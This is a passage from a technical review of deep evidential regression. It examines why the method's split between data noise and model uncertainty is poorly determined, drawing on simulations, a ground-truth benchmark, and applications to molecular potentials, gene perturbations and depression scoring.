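A larger simulation is consistent with this. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025), in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, trained evidential networks to approximate calculations of particle collisions. On noise-free data, a network with the penalty was about as accurate as one with ν fixed at 2α instead, as Meinert and Lavin had proposed. When they added noise only within a narrow energy range, the network with the penalty did significantly worse. The leak could explain this, but they did not test the cause.

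### Changing the estimates and the loss

Meinert and colleagues first proposed reading the same outputs differently:

- aleatoric uncertainty: w = √(β(1 + ν)/(αν)) instead of √(β/(α − 1))
- epistemic uncertainty: 1/√ν instead of √(β/(ν(α − 1)))

On the cubic curve, the first change corrects the noise estimate from at most 0.7 to about 3. This works because the likelihood determines w but not the old estimate. However, w also grows where the network fits badly, as does the variance in Nix and Weigend's network.

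The second change is less of an improvement. The new epistemic estimate is the ratio of the two old estimates, both expressed as standard deviations. It has no units, so it can only be used to compare inputs, and it still depends entirely on ν. Much of the pattern that the old definition showed as epistemic now appears in the aleatoric estimate, so on the cubic curve that pattern largely reflected the width of the predictive distribution.

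They then changed the penalty by dividing the error by w, and raising the result to a power p of 1 or 2:

λ |(y − γ)/w|ᵖ (2ν + α)

Amini and colleagues had used a similar standard score in their test with uneven noise. If w matches the noise, the average of |y − γ|/w is about 0.80 whether σ is 0.01 or 0.1, so the pressure on ν is the same in quiet and noisy regions. Dividing by w made no significant difference on the cubic curve, as expected, because the noise there is the same everywhere.

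Their last change was to replace the Student-t with a Gaussian, which removes α altogether:

L = log σ² + (1 + λν)(y − γ)²/σ², with σ² = β/ν

Apart from a constant and a factor of two, this is Nix and Weigend's loss plus a penalty on ν. The noise level again doesn't affect how strongly the loss pushes ν, but the loss still has no useful minimum. For a given ν, the best σ² is 1 + λν times the true noise variance, and the remaining loss grows with ν as log(1 + λν). Minimising the loss therefore sends ν to zero, and the noise estimate is too high until ν reaches it. With λ = 2, for example, ν = 0.5 would double the estimated variance.

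On the cubic curve, 50 networks trained with this loss and λ = 2 gave similar average results but varied much more from run to run. According to Meinert and colleagues, ν falls more slowly with the original loss because it has two evidence parameters and includes α in the likelihood, so the result depends less on the random starting values. This is how they explain why the method is "unreasonably effective". The redundant parameters that make the split ambiguous also slow training enough that the split still looks plausible.

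On the binary pulse, the Gaussian-based loss gave a better noise estimate and a roughly symmetric epistemic uncertainty. Meinert and colleagues present this as support for normalising the errors. But the experiment also replaced the Student-t and removed α, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from normalisation.

Lightning UQ Box, a software toolkit, has adopted the Gaussian-based loss and the 1/√ν estimate. Its documentation still gives the aleatoric uncertainty as √(β/(α − 1)), although this loss does not contain α, so training never fits α to the data. It then adds the squares of the two uncertainties to get a total. The aleatoric uncertainty is in the units of the outcome and the epistemic uncertainty has no units, so their relative weight in the total changes if the user switches from metres to centimetres.

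Meinert and colleagues wrote that "we cannot fundamentally fix the underlying issue" and recommended treating the method as a heuristic in which only relative differences in epistemic uncertainty are meaningful. They still consider it valuable when high uncertainty is used only to hand a decision to a person. Even this use is limited, because data noise leaks into the epistemic uncertainty and can change which inputs rank highest.

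### Comparing networks with retrained ones

Meinert and colleagues could check the noise estimate against a known value, but they had no reference value for the epistemic uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues created a reference distribution for the same cubic curve. They generated datasets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points, again with a noise variance of 9. For each size, they trained an ordinary network on each of 100 fresh datasets to predict a mean and a standard deviation, and measured how much the predictions varied across datasets. The evidential networks had the same architecture, with one hidden layer of 32 units, and were trained for 5,000 epochs.

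The simulations covered both inner and outer losses. The regularised versions rewarded entropy, with λ = 0.01, instead of using Amini and colleagues' penalty. The simulations therefore test evidential learning more generally and do not show how the original loss would compare with the reference.

The evidential networks predicted the mean about as well as the ordinary ones, but their epistemic uncertainty did not match the reference. With the outer loss, the distribution of the mean shrank towards a single point, as the theorems predict, and the entropy reward did not bring it closer to the reference. The distribution of the variance was harder to interpret because it had not converged. Jürgens and colleagues plot these results but give no numerical distances for regression.

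Linear regression gives a rough estimate of how much the reference should change with dataset size. With k free parameters, the average variance of the fitted mean is kσ²/N. If the network behaved like a model with ten free parameters, this variance would be 0.9 for 100 points and 0.09 for 1,000, corresponding to ν = 10 and ν = 100. With the entropy reward, the optimal ν at a training input is 2 for the inner loss and 1/λ = 100 for the outer loss, regardless of N. Either loss could therefore match the reference at one dataset size by chance, but not at all three.

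They also trained 40 networks for up to 10,000 epochs on the same 1,000 points, changing only the random starting weights. The fitted parameters varied considerably from run to run. In a similar classification experiment with 40 starting points and up to 15,000 epochs, the parameters kept growing under the outer loss and varied widely under the inner loss. Adding regularisation greatly reduced the variation.

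These repeated runs are the most direct evidence that the data do not determine the split, since the data were identical every time. Regularised runs can agree and still be wrong, because their agreement may come from the regulariser. Users also cannot judge how far to trust the single network they have trained from the average of the 50 cubic runs.

### How far these simulations generalise

A small simulation can refute a general claim. If the standard formula gives 0.7 where the noise is 3, on a smooth curve with plenty of data, it does not reliably measure noise. Small networks also make it practical to record every output at every epoch, which let Meinert and colleagues trace how ν changed during training. In a large network, one would usually see only the final estimate.

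The simulations can't show how large the errors will be in other settings. A network with one input has to learn how uncertainty varies along a line, while a network for images must also learn which images resemble each other, and this could either strengthen or hide the effect of learning speed. The simulations also used few combinations of optimiser, learning rate and training length, which should matter if the explanation is right. A stronger test would vary these settings one at a time and check whether the ranking of inputs stays the same. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first limitation with 13 datasets that combine real inputs with simulated outcomes, so that the correct uncertainties are known.

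The results also do not show that an ensemble would avoid the same problem. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that when several networks fit one fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement comes from their random starting weights, and a training setting determines how much they disagree.

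## Tests against known uncertainty and the effect of a wrong model

Real datasets do not show the true noise level at each input or how uncertain a learner should be about the mean, so researchers have to generate the outcomes themselves to test the split. The cubic curve test used generated outcomes, but with only one input variable and one noise level. Other tests use more varied inputs or several levels and patterns of noise.

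### Injected noise

In *DeepUQ*, Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024) added Gaussian noise of known size to two simple problems. In one, the network learned a straight line; in the other, it predicted the sum of the pixel values in synthetic 32 × 32 pixel galaxy images. The outcomes ranged from 0 to 2, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. Half of the experiments had noise in the outcomes and half had it in the inputs, where its effect on the outcome can be calculated. For example, independent noise on each of the 1,024 pixels gives their sum a noise standard deviation √1024 = 32 times as large.

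Nevin and colleagues ran 12 experiments each with evidential regression and an ensemble of ten networks. Both methods' noise estimates increased with the injected noise but were often inaccurate. Nevin and colleagues called an estimate calibrated if the true noise was within one standard deviation of the test-set predictions. The ensemble met this standard in seven experiments and evidential regression in two. The evidential networks mostly overestimated low noise and underestimated medium and high noise.

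The standard is harder to meet for a method whose predictions vary little, because less variation means a smaller tolerance. The noise was the same for every input, so an ideal method would give identical predictions and have no tolerance. The count of two out of twelve may therefore make evidential regression look worse than it was.

The two methods' estimates also measure different things. The ensemble's estimate is based on the average variance its members predict, which leaves out their disagreement, while the evidential estimate reflects the total uncertainty. Nevin and colleagues adopted two of Meinert and colleagues' changes, dividing the error in the penalty by the width of the Student-t and using this width as the aleatoric estimate. The width is the same everywhere on the equal-likelihood curve, so it can't be used to tell how a network divides its uncertainty. With 90,000 training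 points on a straight line, there should be almost no model uncertainty, so the width should match the noise, and a mismatch means the predictive distribution itself is wrong.

### Real inputs with generated outcomes

Wizgall and colleagues tested the split directly. They kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets, on subjects such as diamonds, concrete and white wine, and replaced the outcomes. For each test they drew a random function from a known prior, evaluated it at the real inputs and added Gaussian noise. The prior was correct because it had generated the data, and they also knew the noise distribution, so they could use Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior distribution of the function given the training data.

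The functions came from three families of priors. Gaussian processes produced functions whose values at similar inputs tend to be similar, sums of 200 decision trees produced functions with jumps, and small neural networks with random weights produced smooth functions. The noise was constant, rose steadily in one direction, was high in two separate regions, or jumped at a boundary. The training data either covered the inputs evenly or left out the 20% of inputs furthest from the centre.

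The tests combined 13 datasets, three priors, four noise patterns and two kinds of coverage into 312 conditions, each repeated with ten random seeds. In the white-wine data with steadily rising noise, the standard deviation of the noise ranged from 0.17 to 0.78, while a typical function varied by about 1. As a check on the calculations, the posterior's 90% intervals contained the true function at 90% of the test points.

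### The target for epistemic uncertainty

The correct aleatoric uncertainty at an input is the variance of the noise that Wizgall and colleagues added there. For epistemic uncertainty, they use the posterior excess risk:

posterior variance of the true mean + (prediction − posterior mean)²

Epistemic uncertainty here is the extra squared error to expect from using the network's prediction instead of the true mean. Suppose that, given the training data, the true mean at some input has a posterior mean of 10 and a posterior variance of 0.25. A network that predicts 10 there has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.25, while one that predicts 12 has an epistemic uncertainty of 4.25.

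Both terms are necessary. The posterior variance alone would be small wherever data are plentiful, even if the network fits them badly. The squared distance from the true function alone would be zero if the network had no data nearby but happened to predict correctly. The reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues averages over possible training sets, whereas this target uses the actual one. The target also includes systematic error that would recur on every dataset, which the spread of the reference distribution does not capture.

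The target is demanding because it assumes access to the prior and the exact noise level at every input, and none of the tested methods has either. Wizgall and colleagues compare only rankings, because many applications need only a ranking and because the size of the risk depends on a loss function that the methods are not given. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimate and the target put the inputs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Multiplying every epistemic estimate by ten wouldn't change the correlation, so the benchmark tests whether the ranking is useful but not whether the numerical split is right.

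### How the evidential methods ranked inputs

Two of the 17 methods output a normal-inverse-gamma (NIG) distribution. One is an evidential network that uses the penalty and uncertainty formulas of Amini and colleagues. The other, NGBoost-NIG, computes its four parameters with a long sequence of small decision trees.

Across methods, the average correlation with the true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Wizgall and colleagues name the evidential network and DEUP, which trains one network to predict another's errors, as the two worst performers. These two came last in the epistemic ranking under all three priors. Methods based on Gaussian processes came first, including SNGP-Het, a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer.

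This is a serious result for evidential regression because its critics had not ruled out using it for ranking. Meinert and colleagues advised users to trust only relative differences in epistemic uncertainty, but on these datasets those were poor too. However, Wizgall and colleagues tested the original formula, β/(ν(α − 1)), not the 1/√ν that Meinert and colleagues had proposed as a replacement. The original penalty also lets noise lower ν, an effect that a normalised penalty would reduce.

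A method's estimates of data noise and model uncertainty should be somewhat correlated, because noisy outcomes reveal less about the function and so leave more posterior variance. The true noise and the true posterior variance had a correlation of 0.42. The evidential network's two estimates had a correlation of 0.57, higher than for an ensemble (0.36) or SNGP-Het (0.46) but equal to that of another neural method, SWAG. The excess over the true correlation was larger for the main target, the evidential network's true posterior excess risk, which had a correlation of only 0.21 with the noise.

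For NGBoost-NIG the correlation was 1.00, so its epistemic estimate ranked the inputs almost exactly by estimated noise. The epistemic estimate is the noise estimate, β/(α − 1), divided by ν, so only ν can make their rankings differ. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that ν did not vary enough to change the order. But ν could also have varied a lot without changing the order, if it fell as the noise estimate rose.

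The loss of NGBoost-NIG pushes ν in that direction. Besides the evidence penalty, it includes the KL divergence to a fixed NIG with γ = 0, ν = 1, α = 2 and β = 1. With a prediction of 0 and α = 3, the point on the equal-likelihood curve with the smallest divergence is at ν = 3.8 if the total variance is 0.5, and at ν = 0.77 if it is 2. Between these two cases, the aleatoric estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.87 and the epistemic one from 0.10 to 1.13, regardless of how much data the learner has.

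### Telling red wine from white

Wizgall and colleagues also trained the methods on white wines and tested whether the epistemic estimates were higher for red wines. Red wines differ so much chemically from white wines that a simple measure of distance from the training data separates them almost perfectly. For a second version of the test, they selected red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, 134 of each on average. The red wines still had unusual combinations of features. The table gives the AUC for both versions, with 95% intervals for the two evidential methods.

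| Method | Correlation of its two estimates | AUC, all wines | AUC, equal distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.57 | 0.48 (0.33–0.63) | 0.57 (0.48–0.65) |
| NGBoost-NIG | 1.00 | 0.67 (0.61–0.73) | 0.56 (0.52–0.60) |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian process with varying noise | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Distance from the training data | – | 0.98 | 0.54 |

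Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so on average the evidential network failed the easy version of the test. Amini and colleagues had reported an AUC of 0.99 for outdoor scenes, but they scored images by the entropy of the whole prediction. This test uses only the epistemic estimate.

The wide interval comes from 15 runs and implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 between them. In some runs the network must have ranked red wines mostly above white ones, and in others mostly below. This variation would be expected if the outputs far from the data depend on how each network happens to extrapolate. The ensemble's interval was only 0.965 to 0.972.

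With distance matched, the evidential network ranked fifth of the 19 methods and variants in this test, but the interval for its score includes 0.5. The ensemble did best with 0.67, and even a perfect epistemic estimate might not do much better. For functions drawn from a Gaussian process, the true posterior variance reached only 0.64, about the same as the ensemble.

SNGP-Het and the Gaussian process with varying noise gave the matched red wines about as much epistemic uncertainty as the white ones, or less, while a standard Gaussian process gave them more. Among the white wines, however, all three tracked the true posterior variance much more closely than the ensemble did. A method can therefore be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other, but one pair of wine datasets isn't enough to establish how common this is.

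### Choosing λ without seeing the split

All of these results depend on how Wizgall and colleagues chose the training settings. For each method and condition, they tried 30 combinations and kept the one with the highest Gaussian likelihood on held-out outcomes, computed with the method's total variance. For the evidential network, the settings included the learning rate, the number of epochs and λ, which could range from 0.001 to 0.3.

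They point out that this procedure doesn't favour any particular split. That makes the comparison fair but creates a problem for evidential regression, where λ and the length of training help determine the split. Two values of λ that give the same predictions and total variance get the same score even if they divide that variance differently, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well the evidential network could rank inputs with the best λ.

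It does show what a user could expect, because a user with real outcomes can't observe the true split either and would have to tune in a similar way. The ensemble and Gaussian-process methods went through the same tuning and still ranked the inputs better.

The network's architecture also mattered. In a smaller experiment, Wizgall and colleagues applied spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch the distances between inputs. The evidential network's correlation with the true posterior excess risk rose by 0.11, and its prediction error fell by about half. Strong weight decay, a more common way to restrict a network, raised the correlation by only 0.02. The loss formula stayed the same throughout, but they retuned the other settings each time, so the gain may come partly from a different λ.

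### When the network cannot represent the true mean

Changing the layers halved the error, so the original network had missed part of the true function. This mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the data is called misspecification. It is a problem for the split between data noise and model uncertainty because a systematic error in the mean looks like extra variance.

Suppose that south-facing houses on a street sell for 303,000 on average and otherwise identical north-facing ones for 297,000. Individual prices vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1,000. A designer who believes that direction doesn't matter builds a network that must give the same outputs for both. With equal numbers of each, the best single prediction is 300,000. Working in thousands, this is always off by 3, so the average squared error is

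3² + 1 = 10,

where 9 comes from the systematic error and 1 from the noise. A network trained on enough sales learns a total variance of about 10. It can divide this total in any way:

| ν | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1/9 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

All three rows give the same probability to every price. Under the benchmark's definition, the last row is right. After many sales, a learner that could tell the houses apart would know both averages almost exactly. Its posterior variance would therefore be near zero, and the squared distance between the prediction and the posterior mean would be 9.

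The 9 only partly fits the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty. It comes from a lack of knowledge about the true relation, but more sales on the same street won't reduce it unless someone changes the network.

An ensemble of such networks would count the shared error as noise. Every member would predict 300 with a variance of 10, so the ensemble would report an aleatoric uncertainty of 10 and an epistemic uncertainty of zero.

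With evidential regression, the result depends on training. The penalty lowers ν in proportion to the average absolute error, which is 3.0 in this example, and this correctly moves some of the systematic error to the epistemic side. But if the prediction were exactly right and the noise variance were 10, the average absolute error would be 2.5 and ν would fall almost as fast, even though the correct epistemic share would be close to zero instead of 90%.

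The same thing happens when a model fits a straight line to a curve, except that the systematic error varies with the input. In the benchmark, every method's estimates followed the posterior variance more closely than the posterior excess risk, so they all missed part of the error in their predictions.

Rankings also depended on whether the prior matched the method. Tree-based methods ranked about four places higher when the true functions came from trees, while neural methods ranked less than one place higher when the functions came from neural networks. The evidential network stayed in the bottom two even with functions from neural networks, so an unsuitable family of functions is probably not the main reason for its poor result.

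### When the noise is not Gaussian

Evidential regression also assumes Gaussian noise. If the noise is not Gaussian, the mismatch mainly affects α, which users read as the amount of evidence about the variance.

Suppose the noise follows a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often than a Gaussian. The evidential likelihood can match this exactly with α = 2. Since 2α is usually interpreted as the equivalent number of observations of the variance, this would imply that the network has seen only four. A network trained on ten million outcomes would have the same α, even though the noise distribution would by then be known almost perfectly.

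A wrong model can also make the evidence look very strong. If every outcome is either 2 above or 2 below the prediction, the likelihood increases with α and never reaches a maximum. The network then outputs enormous evidence for a Gaussian whose peak is at a value that never occurs. The two groups of houses have a similar effect, because their prices form two peaks around the shared prediction. Whether the evidence looks weak or strong, ν remains as undetermined as before.

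The evidence penalty would limit α in practice. Wizgall et al. and Nevin et al. both used only Gaussian noise, so their benchmarks don't measure how much assuming the wrong noise family matters after training.

### Symmetry and molecules without noise

The designer of the house-price network imposed a symmetry that the data don't have. Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*. An equivariant network's output changes in step with its input, so rotating the input rotates the prediction, while an invariant network's output stays the same. The paper starts from a known theorem that an invariant network's mean squared error is at least the variance of the true function within each group of inputs the network must treat alike, averaged over the groups. In the house-price example, this minimum is 9.

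One study introduces the term "aleatoric bleed" for the mean squared difference between the estimated and the true aleatoric uncertainty. In one test, networks had to learn a noise-free pattern of arrows in space. A network with an unsuitable built-in symmetry could not fit the pattern and predicted a very high variance instead, while a network without built-in symmetry fitted it well. This confirms that an error in the mean can appear as noise. However, these networks output an ordinary mean and variance, so the test doesn't show how evidential regression would divide the error between data noise and model uncertainty.

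Berman and colleagues used evidential regression to predict properties of small molecules from the QM9s dataset. The true aleatoric uncertainty is zero because the properties come from a deterministic calculation. They compared GIN, a network without built-in geometric symmetry, with a network whose predictions don't change when the molecule is rotated, shifted or reflected. This symmetry is correct for the properties they tested. The table shows four of the ten properties, with errors in standard deviations of the property.

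| Property | GIN, mean absolute error | GIN, bleed | Invariant, mean absolute error | Invariant, bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal energy | 0.26 | 0.033 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| Gap between electron energy levels | 0.69 | 0.001 | 0.73 | 3.029 |
| Free energy of atomisation | 0.80 | 0.000 | 0.77 | 0.001 |
| Spatial extent of the electrons | 0.86 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.001 |

Berman and colleagues found that neither accuracy nor built-in symmetry explained which network had the lower bleed. The invariant network's bleed also differed greatly between the energy gap and the free energy, although its errors were similar, at 0.73 and 0.77. Both errors are close to the 0.80 expected from always predicting the average of a normally distributed property. Neither property had any noise, but the bleed of 3.029 for the energy gap corresponds to a typical predicted noise variance of about 1.7, more than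 the property's entire variance of 1. For the free energy, the typical predicted noise variance is below 0.04.

The small bleed values aren't evidence of a good split either. Berman and colleagues set the penalty weight λ to 0.1 or 1, far above the 0.01 used in the cubic experiment, because training was sensitive to this choice. The penalty favours an aleatoric estimate of zero, which is correct for data without noise, so a network can achieve a low bleed without having learned anything about the noise. The published bleed values also leave out the epistemic estimates, so they don't show whether those estimates accounted for the large errors.

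A much larger network, with 37 million parameters, predicted whole molecular spectra accurately, with R² scores (the share of variance explained) above 0.9. But in the example that Berman and colleagues plot, the aleatoric estimate closely follows the epistemic one along the spectrum. They conclude that the network tends to misclassify rapid changes in the signal as noise.

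## Uses on real data and what they can show

Wizgall and colleagues compared the split with a known answer, which is not possible with real outcomes. Applied studies instead test whether the epistemic score helps with decisions such as which pixels to ignore, which molecules to calculate next or which patients' scores a clinician should review. Evidential regression does well on some of these tests, but a score that involves no split might do equally well, as Meinert and colleagues found for depth estimation.

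### Depth estimation without the split

Amini and colleagues used the epistemic score to discard doubtful pixels and to flag unfamiliar images. A robot could likewise use it to ignore part of a depth map or to stop. Meinert and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original training and testing scripts and the same image pairs, changing only the quantity used as epistemic uncertainty. They tried the published score and two replacements of their own: the width of the Student-t, which was meant to measure data noise, and 1/√ν.

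The published score and the width gave nearly the same results for discarding pixels and for calibration, while 1/√ν was less helpful. The likelihood determines the width but not ν, so the useful part of the published score was the width, which does not depend on the split between data noise and model uncertainty.

This can happen because the squared ratio of the published score to the width is α/((α − 1)(1 + ν)), which is close to 1 when ν is small and α is well above 1. With ν = 0.1 and α = 5, for example, the two differ by only 7%. The near-equality also explains an odd result in the original paper, where intervals built from epistemic uncertainty alone were well calibrated against measured depths. Those intervals were about as wide as ones built from the whole predictive distribution.

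As a control, Meinert and colleagues trained a network with Nix and Weigend's Gaussian loss, which has no epistemic output, and used its predicted standard deviation as the epistemic score. After 26,000 training iterations, this score was well calibrated. After 45,000, it was less well calibrated but better at separating the indoor scenes from the unfamiliar outdoor ones. An ordinary predicted variance can therefore detect unfamiliar images, and how well it does so depends on when training stops.

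They could only speculate about the reason. In their synthetic experiments, the predicted width was many times larger than the true noise wherever the network fitted badly. If the real noise is small, as it may be in much of the depth data, a large width mostly indicates a bad fit. The evidence is limited to plots for one easy pair of datasets. Still, this is the right kind of control, and most applied studies don't include one.

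### Choosing which molecules to calculate

Soleimany, Amini and colleagues applied evidential regression to molecular property prediction in 2021, and Meinert and colleagues cite their work as an early use in a field where mistakes matter. In antibiotic screening, a confidence score can help chemists decide which promising candidates to test in the laboratory. Much of the later work is instead about deciding whether to use computing time on a quantum-mechanical calculation for a molecule or trust the network's prediction.

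Garain, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning*, compared evidential regression with an ensemble on two collections of calculated molecular properties, QM9 and WS22. Neither method's raw uncertainties matched its errors, so the researchers applied three standard corrections after training. One of these, isotonic regression, learns a non-decreasing function from the stated uncertainty to the observed error. It can make neighbouring values equal but cannot reverse their order, so it corrects the scale of the uncertainties and leaves their ranking almost unchanged.

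On QM9, a simple threshold on the recalibrated evidential network's uncertainty picked out thousands of predictions with low uncertainty and low error, whereas the same rule was too conservative with the ensemble. On WS22, which tests generalisation to less familiar geometries, the gain came from the ensemble. After recalibration, it reached similar accuracy with 4,546 fewer training points and avoided more than 20% of the redundant calculations. Recalibration can produce such a saving without improving how molecules are ranked by uncertainty, because rescaling the uncertainties changes how many molecules cross a fixed threshold.

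The preprint *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification in Molecular Machine Learning* (2025) compares an evidential layer on an equivariant graph network with an ensemble of ANI models. The difference between their results may therefore come from the networks rather than from how they estimate uncertainty. Recalibration also fits the scores to observed errors, which include every source of error, so a recalibrated epistemic score estimates total uncertainty.

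### Neural-network potentials against ensembles

An interatomic potential gives the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Chemists train networks to approximate slow quantum-mechanical calculations of these forces, then use the networks to simulate how the atoms move. If a simulation reaches configurations unlike the training data, the predicted forces can be so wrong that the atoms collide or fly apart. The usual remedy is active learning, which means finding configurations where the network is uncertain, calculating their forces with quantum mechanics, and retraining on the results.

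In *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials does not consistently outperform model ensembles*, Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023) compared the original evidential approach with three alternatives on three problems of increasing difficulty. The alternatives were an ensemble of four or five networks, a single network that predicts a variance, and a Gaussian mixture model, which measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal features.

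On small organic molecules, where the test configurations came from the same simulations as the training ones, evidential regression had the best average score on every measure of uncertainty except calibration. But its uncertainties covered eight orders of magnitude. Tan and colleagues attribute this range to training pushing ν, α and β towards their lower limits. The epistemic formula then divides one tiny number by the product of two others, so the result can vary enormously even when the actual errors do not. These values may still rank the predictions usefully, but they mean very little as variances.

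The advantage disappeared further from the training data. For ammonia, the networks trained on 78 low-energy geometries and then simulated the molecule at up to 1,000 kelvin. The simulations were stable 50% of the time with the ensemble and 42% with evidential regression. All the networks had the same training data at this stage, so these figures mostly reflect the accuracy of the forces. The results after each method had chosen 40 new geometries are a better test of the uncertainty. The share of stable simulations rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for the ensemble, the evidential network and the network with a predicted variance, and by 52 for the mixture model. Only the ensemble then predicted the energy barrier of the reaction accurately.

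On silica glass, evidential regression was arguably the worst at ranking errors. When Tan and colleagues used it to search for configurations with high uncertainty, they found structures with energies below any in the training set, while the other methods led to high-energy ones. They concluded that evidential regression was not preferable for any of the three problems. Drug researchers found a similar pattern in *Uncertainty estimation for bioactivity assessment*, where evidential models did best when the test compounds resembled the training compounds, and ensembles did best on new families of molecules.

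### Newer potentials

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, attributed the earlier failures to the design of the networks. Their method, eIP, estimates uncertainty separately for each atom and direction. It also replaces the Gaussian assumption with quantile regression, which handles skewed or heavy-tailed errors better. On silica glass, eIP separated large errors from small ones better than a four-member ensemble that took four times as long to train.

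They also trained eIP on 1%, 5%, 30% and 100% of a set of 400,000 molecular configurations. The average epistemic uncertainty fell with more data, as epistemic uncertainty should. But the force errors fell too, so any score that tracks the errors would also have fallen, probably including an ordinary predicted variance.

In a demonstration with water, Xu and colleagues used the evidential uncertainty to steer simulations towards unfamiliar configurations, which they then added to the training data. The first simulations collapsed almost at once, but after two rounds of retraining they stayed stable for at least 50 picoseconds. This method therefore works in practice, but Xu and colleagues compared it with ordinary simulation, not with using an ensemble to select configurations, so the results can't show how much the evidential uncertainty contributed.

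The latest version is e²IP, from Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials*. A force has three components, so its uncertainty is a 3 × 3 covariance matrix, which can be pictured as an ellipsoid that should rotate with the molecule. The uncertainties in e²IP do rotate this way, unlike those in eIP. The table gives results for liquid water. The energy score measures the quality of the whole predicted distribution. Lower is better in every column except coverage, which should be 95%.

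| Method | Mean force error | Coverage of 95% intervals | Calibration error | Energy score | Milliseconds per atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.386 | 25.5% | 0.380 | 0.64 | 0.463 |
| Same ensemble, recalibrated | 0.386 | 93.1% | 0.256 | 0.67 | 0.463 |
| Ensemble with predicted variances | 0.492 | 97.0% | 0.139 | 0.73 | 0.463 |
| eIP | 0.499 | 65.2% | 0.314 | 2.15 | 0.094 |
| e²IP | 0.471 | 91.0% | 0.114 | 0.68 | 0.102 |

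In Wang and colleagues' table, the plain ensemble has a better energy score (0.64) than e²IP (0.68), although they write that e²IP has the best of all the methods. The ensemble also predicts the forces more accurately. e²IP is better calibrated, faster and better at ranking errors. Its epistemic score had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the force error, against 0.61 for the ensemble. On silica glass that was hotter and deformed faster than in training, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.775 for e²IP and 0.790 for the ensemble, and the ensemble's force error was about a third lower.

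These results are good for a single network, and better than the wine test suggested, but they don't make the split identifiable. In e²IP, a number κ takes the place of ν, and a matrix Σ₀ sets the shape of the noise. The likelihood depends on them only through (1 + 1/κ)Σ₀, so the equal-likelihood curve still exists in three dimensions. The penalty again favours a small κ. Wang and colleagues test the calibration of the whole predictive distribution and the ranking by epistemic uncertainty, but they don't compare this ranking with a ranking by total uncertainty from the same network.

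### Noise in a calculated force

The correct split is nearly known here, as it was for the molecules Berman and colleagues used. Tan and colleagues treat calculated training data as free of aleatoric error. Xu and colleagues agree, provided the calculations are strict enough. If they are right, all the uncertainty is epistemic, so a chemist needs only the total.

Others in the field do see noise in these data. Dai and colleagues count the approximations in the quantum-mechanical method as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, and Wang and colleagues mention thermal fluctuations and numerical error. Numerical error is a plausible source, but the other two are less convincing. An approximate method gives the same wrong force every time for the same atomic positions, so its error is a bias relative to nature, not noise in the training data. Thermal motion changes the positions, but the network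 receives those as input. While specialists disagree about what an aleatoric estimate should contain, a good error ranking can't show whether the estimate is right.

### Gene perturbations and depression scores

Biological and clinical data have real noise, so the split could matter more there. *PRESCRIBE* (Cheng, Chi and colleagues, 2025) predicts how a cell's gene activity changes after a researcher disrupts one or two genes. To decide which predictions to discard, it uses a confidence score that combines the two uncertainties rather than separating them. The score adds the evidence for a prediction to the negative entropy of the predicted distribution, so it falls when either kind of uncertainty rises.

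The evidence comes from an estimate of how densely the training data cover similar perturbations, as in the Natural Posterior Network. An additional loss trains the score to rank perturbations in the same order as a reference calculated from the measured cells. The method uses information that the original evidential loss lacks, so its successes don't support that loss.

In one test that is better than most, Cheng and colleagues compared pairs of disrupted genes with both, one or neither in the training data, keeping the average reference distance about the same in all three groups. Confidence fell as more genes were missing from the training data, and this trend was clearer than for the alternatives. This suggests that the combined score responds to unfamiliarity and not just to difficulty, but the result does not apply to the score's epistemic part.

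The filtering results are harder to judge. Cheng and colleagues report accuracy gains of over 3% after discarding the least confident predictions. In a control, they discarded 5% at random. This should on average leave the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity unchanged, but it fell from 58.4% to 53.4%. With that much chance variation, a gain of a few points on any one dataset is weak evidence, although seeing gains on all three datasets strengthens it.

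*EviDep* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stays much closer to the original method. Its network estimates the severity of depression from audio and video recordings, and the uncertainty is meant to show which estimates need a closer look. The network has three evidential outputs, one for what the audio and video have in common and one for each alone, all trained with the loss of Amini and colleagues. The method uses both counts of evidence, 2ν + α in the penalty and ν + 2α when combining the three outputs.

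On a test set with scores from 0 to 63, Liu and colleagues sorted the recordings into quarters by epistemic uncertainty. The average error rose from 2.12 points in the least uncertain quarter to 7.07 in the most uncertain. For the 20% of estimates with the lowest uncertainty, the average error was 3.05 points lower than for a random 20% and 1.28 points higher than for the 20% that a perfect ranking would select. A clinic could use a ranking like this. But Liu and colleagues don't report how well the aleatoric or total uncertainty from the same network would have ranked the estimates, so we can't tell whether the result depends on the split.

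They also added noise to the recordings' features. Both uncertainties rose, which they take as a sign that the outputs respond to degraded input. It is hard to say what result would have counted against the method, because degraded recordings carry less information, which would justify higher aleatoric uncertainty, and also look unlike the training data, which would justify higher epistemic uncertainty.

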